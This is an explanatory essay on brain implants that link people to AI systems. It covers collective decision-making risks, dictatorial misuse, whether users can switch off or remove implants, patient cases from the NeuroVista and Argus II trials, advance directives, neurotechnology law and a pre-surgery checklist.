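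Close links could also make a group less wise. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, because their mistakes mostly cancel out. If the link makes them all reach the same conclusion, and that conclusion is no better than one person's, they will be right only 60% of the time. Sharing information might raise that figure, but the group would no longer have members who think differently enough to notice a shared mistake.

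Democracies would also have to decide how many votes a hivemind gets. A thousand people who always reached one joint decision would cast a thousand identical votes. Giving them a single vote would deny individual votes to people who might still be separate persons. And if an AI system organised their thoughts, its owner might influence all thousand votes at once.

### Rule that nobody could overturn

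Rafferty (2020), in *A new x-risk factor*, warned that brain interfaces could help a dictatorship last. Governments could monitor their subjects' thoughts and use brain stimulation to punish or remove dissenting ones. Rafferty (2021) argued that both the surveillance and the stimulation raise the risk of global totalitarianism.

Past dictatorships needed the cooperation of guards, soldiers and officials, any of whom could change their minds. Plotters could meet in secret, and people could hate the government without showing it. A device that detected anger and calmed it might stop such opposition before anyone acted. A regime that also controlled every country would have no foreign rival to bring it down, so its rule might never end.

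The technology is a long way from letting a dictator read and control minds, because current implants cannot read spontaneous thoughts, let alone political opinions. Doing so in detail would also take long experiments on living brains, so superhuman AI may well arrive first and give a dictator easier methods. Much surveillance is already possible with cameras and phones. Using implants to change a person's mood is more realistic, but making people calmer would not necessarily make them obedient.

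A government is also more likely to take over implants people already have than to force surgery on millions of people. After a coup, new rulers could control someone through an implant she bought to help with work or low mood. They could not do this to people who had refused implants, so a government that wanted such control would have a strong reason to make refusing as hard as possible.

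## Whether a person can get out again

If a woman can leave an AI system and carry on with her life, she has been using a device. If she cannot leave, or can no longer want to, she is much closer to having been absorbed. Getting out can mean four different things:

- Switching off. The device stops recording or stimulating.
- Removing the hardware. A surgeon takes out the electrodes, wires and battery.
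- Regaining earlier abilities and habits. The person can again do what she did before, without help.
- Still wanting to return. The person she has become would choose to go back.

A company could truthfully call an implant reversible because it has an off switch, even if its users could not manage without it.

### Switching off

Turning a device off takes seconds, but the effects are hard to predict. *Integrating precision medicine in the study and clinical treatment* describes a man with severe OCD who forgot the charger for his device on a four-day trip. After the battery ran down, all his symptoms came back within about 24 hours, including depression and thoughts of suicide. He presumably knew he could not recharge it, so fear may have made his symptoms worse.

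The patient in *Sustained Recovery in a Treatment-Refractory Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder Patient* had the opposite experience. With stimulation, his OCD score fell from 22 to 3 on a 40-point scale. Nine months after surgery, he was still well when a routine check found that his battery had died long before, though nobody could tell when. Because the trial was blinded, he had not known whether he was receiving current. The stimulation may have had a lasting effect, or he may have recovered for some other reason.

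In Parkinson's disease, movement gets worse whenever long-term stimulation stops abruptly. *Retrospective Multicenter Analysis of Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson's Disease Patients* still found that most people whose batteries ran out avoided a dangerous withdrawal syndrome. In *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 publications and found a few patients who had nearly died in intensive care after losing stimulation. Two others had a crisis because they could not afford an emergency replacement.

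### Removing the hardware

Infection was the most common reason for removal in that review, and reported infection rates ranged from 1.6% to 46.7%. Broken wires, shifted electrodes and dead batteries were also common reasons. Some patients had their implants removed because they had recovered, including people whose chronic pain or Tourette's tics had gone away.

Removal is often partial. A surgeon may take out the battery but leave the wires in the brain. Of the 100 publications, only three explicitly defined removal, and 44 included repairs or replacements under similar terms. A buyer who hears that surgeons have safely removed a device therefore has reason to ask which parts they took out.

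Brain tissue also forms a scar around an electrode, and removing the electrode does not bring back any neurons that died. The gene therapy that Merge Labs would need might be even harder to reverse, since no surgeon could take the added proteins out of the neurons. The designers would need to build in a way to switch the new genes off.

### Regaining earlier abilities and habits

People rearrange their lives around an implant, and those changes can outlast it. Switching off a device that treats an illness would bring back the illness, but it wouldn't necessarily restore a relationship that broke down after the surgery. The New Yorker's *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* cites a 2006 French study of patients whose brain stimulation had otherwise succeeded. Two years after surgery, 65% had gone through a breakdown in their marriage or relationship, and 64% wanted to leave their careers.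 The philosopher Frederic Gilbert suspects that some couples had built their relationship around the illness.

Nobody knows how well a healthy person would recover her old abilities after an implant was removed, because healthy people have not lived with such implants. A student would probably keep the French words that a memory implant had helped her learn. But a woman who had let an AI link plan her work for ten years would lose those plans when the link was removed, and might have to relearn how to plan. Her employer might also have stopped hiring people who work unaided.

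Patients with a progressive disease may not be able to return to the condition they were in before getting an implant. A man with ALS who gives up his speech implant after five years will have less muscle control than he had before the operation.

### The woman who became one with her implant

Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, had a seizure about once a week and never knew when one was coming. During one, she fell down some stairs and shattered her jaw. In November 2010, when she was 49, a surgeon laid a strip with 16 electrodes on the surface of her brain. She was one of 15 people in a trial conducted by NeuroVista, a Seattle company.

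The implant only recorded her brain signals. It sent them to a unit in her chest, which relayed them to a receiver she carried. Computers learned the patterns that came before her seizures, and a red light on the receiver warned her about 15 minutes before a seizure, giving her time to take a drug that prevented it.

In *Embodiment and Estrangement*, Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) interviewed six of the participants. Four felt more confident or more in control. Leggett, who appears as Patient 6, went much further and said of the device, "it was me, it became me". She could cook and bathe safely, and make decisions without worrying about what might happen.

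NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013, after spending $70 million on the technology and the trial. Doctors told one woman in the trial that her brain implant had to come out, because nobody would be there to fix it if a wire broke or the battery failed. Her husband looked into a second mortgage to keep it. Vooijs and colleagues report that she finally consented to the removal and called switching the device off "the beginning of a mourning period". Afterwards she was confused, disoriented and anxious. The trial offered no counselling, and she still wept about the device when a reporter visited her in 2020.

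Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, call the removal of her implant non-voluntary. She agreed to it, but her only alternative was to keep a device in her head that nobody would maintain, so her agreement is weak evidence that she wanted it out. Cassinadri and Ienca use the theory of the extended mind to argue that removing such a device can harm the mind itself, and they conclude that sponsors and researchers have a moral duty to keep it working. One can accept that duty without deciding whether the device was part of her mind, since she plainly lost her safety and confidence.

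Hannah Galvin, who was in the same trial, hated her implant. She had tried to ignore her epilepsy, but the implant correctly detected up to a hundred tiny seizures a day, so its warning light flashed constantly. She felt as if someone else was in her head, became depressed, and was enormously relieved when the implant came out. Requiring everyone to keep their implant would have been as bad for her as removal was for Leggett.

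Leggett's device never sent a signal into her brain, and in bandwidth it was about as far from a merger as an implant can be. Losing it still felt to her like losing part of herself. Her case is unusual, though, because the predictions were remarkably effective for only three of the ten people who completed the trial.

### Bionic eyes without a maker

Second Sight, an American company, sold the Argus II, an implant that stimulates the retina to give blind people a crude sense of light and dark. According to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*, more than 350 people received one. The company began phasing it out in 2019, nearly collapsed soon after, and by February 2022 was planning to move into a different business.

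Much of what is known about the users comes from an investigation by Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris for IEEE Spectrum. Science Friday quotes their account of Barbara Campbell, who had used her implant for four years. She was changing trains in the New York subway when she heard a few beeps, and the patches of light and dark disappeared. Another user called the company and learned that it had just laid off its staff and that he would not get his upgrades.

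Leggett lost a working device because nobody would maintain it. Second Sight's users kept theirs, but once the company stopped its support, a single broken part could end a user's artificial sight for good. A dead implant can also cause medical complications or interfere with an MRI scan, and removing it can be painful and expensive.

In *Your eyes will be discontinued*, Sandberg asks how far a company is responsible for devices that become part of people. The question is harder for an AI link than for a retinal implant. The link would depend on outside computers and on an AI model that its maker might retire, so it could stop working even if every implanted part still worked.

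### "Disconnect me if my values change"

Before merging with an AI, a cautious person might sign an advance directive, a document that sets out what should happen if she later cannot decide for herself. Zohny and Savulescu consider a directive that would end a merger if it took someone too far from her core values. This should work if she loses the capacity to decide. But the merger might leave her able to reason well with different values, and she might then tell her doctors to ignore the directive.

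In one example, a woman with Parkinson's disease asks in advance that treatment preserve her personality. Brain stimulation controls her tremor but makes her more impulsive and gives her new interests. Her doctors offer an adjustment that might reverse these changes, and she refuses because she likes the way she is now.

Real patients have refused to give up their implants in similar circumstances. Vooijs and colleagues describe a woman with depression who attempted suicide after receiving an implant and felt detached from herself. Her doctors wanted to remove the device, but she refused. Another woman's implant did not help her OCD but made her happier, and she asked to have it left on.

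Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, give the case for following a patient's present wish. A competent patient can normally overrule her earlier directive, and a change of preference does not show that she has lost her autonomy. She also knows what living with the device is like, which nobody can know before the operation.

The argument for honouring the earlier wish is that the device may have caused the refusal. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin, writing about dementia in *Life's Dominion* (1993), argued that people have an interest in the shape of their whole lives, which their earlier decisions can protect. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that this could sacrifice the present patient to values the patient no longer holds. Dworkin was writing about patients who had lost the ability to judge their lives as a whole. A merged person might be better at this than ever, so his argument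 is weaker here unless the device has distorted her judgement.

Gilbert, Ienca and Cook proposed in 2023 that the law should recognise someone like Leggett as a new "symbiotic person" whose consent is needed before anyone removes the device. This would have strengthened her position, but it would also protect a device that made its users fond of it, and companies would have a reason to build one to keep their customers.

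A directive that orders a pause is easier to defend than one that orders removal. Doctors could turn the device down for an agreed period and ask the person what she wants both before and during the pause, much as the Dutch patient's doctors asked him to choose while his stimulation was off. They should follow her answers if the two agree, and otherwise put off anything they can't undo. A pause would be risky for someone whose illness returns within a day, and it might fail in a full merger, because a person who depended on the link to think might be unable to answer without it.

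### What the law covers

As of late 2026, most laws written specifically for neurotechnology protect data. In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ruled for Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought a headset from the American company Emotiv, and ordered the company to delete his brain data. The headset only recorded, so the court did not have to rule on stimulation. A later case could go further, because Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity as well as information from it.

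In the United States, Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. The proposed federal MIND Act would have the Federal Trade Commission study how companies use such data and recommend rules. Laws like these might have let Leggett control her recordings, but they would not have let her keep her implant.

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers devices that act on the brain as well as those that record from it, but it does not bind governments. Zhao and Lin report that it calls for continued care and support after research ends. Because they miscount the publications in Vooijs and colleagues' review, their account of this provision is worth checking against UNESCO's own text.

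China issued ethics guidelines for brain-computer interfaces in 2024, for neurotechnology research in 2025 and for the review of clinical studies in January 2026. They cover research on stimulation and let participants withdraw at any time, but Zhao and Lin found nothing in them about what happens to the implant afterwards. Hubei province has set a fee of 3,139 yuan for removing one. Zhao and Lin worry that patients will be pushed towards removal surgery because it has a set price, while there is no arrangement for keeping an implant.

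| | Data | Stimulation | Who owns the device | Continued support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation | Yes | Yes | No binding rule | Reportedly, but not binding |
| Chile's 2023 ruling | Yes | No | No | No |
| Laws in four US states | Yes | No | No | No |
| Proposed MIND Act | Study only | No | No | No |
| China's ethics guidelines | Yes | In research | No | Very little |

Medical regulators check whether a stimulating implant is safe enough to sell, but their approval does not guarantee that its maker will stay in business. Contracts mostly determine who owns the implant. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* asks whether a manufacturer should keep its rights over a device, and over the AI that runs it, once both are part of someone's body. It argues for a halt to non-medical implants until researchers understand their effects on the mind.

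### A procedure for users and reviewers

Before surgery, the prospective user should get written answers to these questions:

- What happens if the device stops suddenly, and who will treat me that night?
- Which parts can a surgeon take out, and how are the people who have had them removed?
- Will it still work if the company closes or retires its AI model?
- Can I leave the study and keep the implant?
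- Who owns the hardware, the software and the recordings?

An ethics committee should refuse to approve a trial if the researchers cannot answer questions about removing the implant and caring for participants afterwards. *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* notes that American review boards don't always require a plan for care after a trial. *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants*, a study of Dutch ethics committees, recommends that reviewers consider removal, later care and psychological harm from the start.

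The user also needs a baseline. Over several weeks before the operation, she should record her mood, sleep and spending, take memory and attention tests, and do unaided the tasks she would most hate to lose the ability to do. She should write down what she values and which changes she would not want, and someone who knows her well should write a separate account. Vooijs and colleagues found no study that had systematically assessed patients' psychological state before and after implantation or removal, so she may have to insist on having a baseline recorded.

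The user should always be able to turn the device down or off, with medical help if stopping suddenly is dangerous. Her doctor may change the settings within limits she has agreed to. The company should not change the settings or the AI's share of control through an update she has not accepted. The device should log every change.

Some signs should lead to a pause and an independent review:

- She spends, rages or takes risks in ways that people close to her do not recognise.
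- She can no longer do one of her baseline tasks without the device.
- She accepts suggestions she would once have rejected, including ones planted as a test.
- She refuses a check that she agreed to before surgery.
- The maker is running out of money, changing hands or ending support.

Thoughts of suicide need a doctor the same day.

When removal of a device is being considered, Zhao and Lin would have reviewers ask how much the user depends on it, whether keeping it is safe, what she wants now, and whether anyone can support it. They favour letting her keep a device that has become part of her life if she wants it and keeping it is safe and practical. Reviewers should add a fifth question, whether the device itself is causing her attachment to it.

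Finally, the contract must say who pays to maintain and remove the implant. According to *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, American insurers can refuse to pay for maintaining an experimental implant even when it works. Some clinicians and ethicists think researchers should not have to pay for removal if the cost would make their research unsustainable. *The ethics of explantation* objects that this puts participants' basic rights below the project's finances.

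The objection is persuasive, because removing an implant costs far less than developing one. One study in Vooijs and colleagues' review put the average cost of removing a deep brain stimulator at $12,729. At that price, removing all 15 NeuroVista implants would have cost about $191,000, or less than 0.3% of what the company spent. Years of batteries, repairs and software would cost far more than removal. Before the first operation, a sponsor should set aside money for both removal and upkeep, in a fund that creditors cannot claim if the sponsor goes bankrupt.
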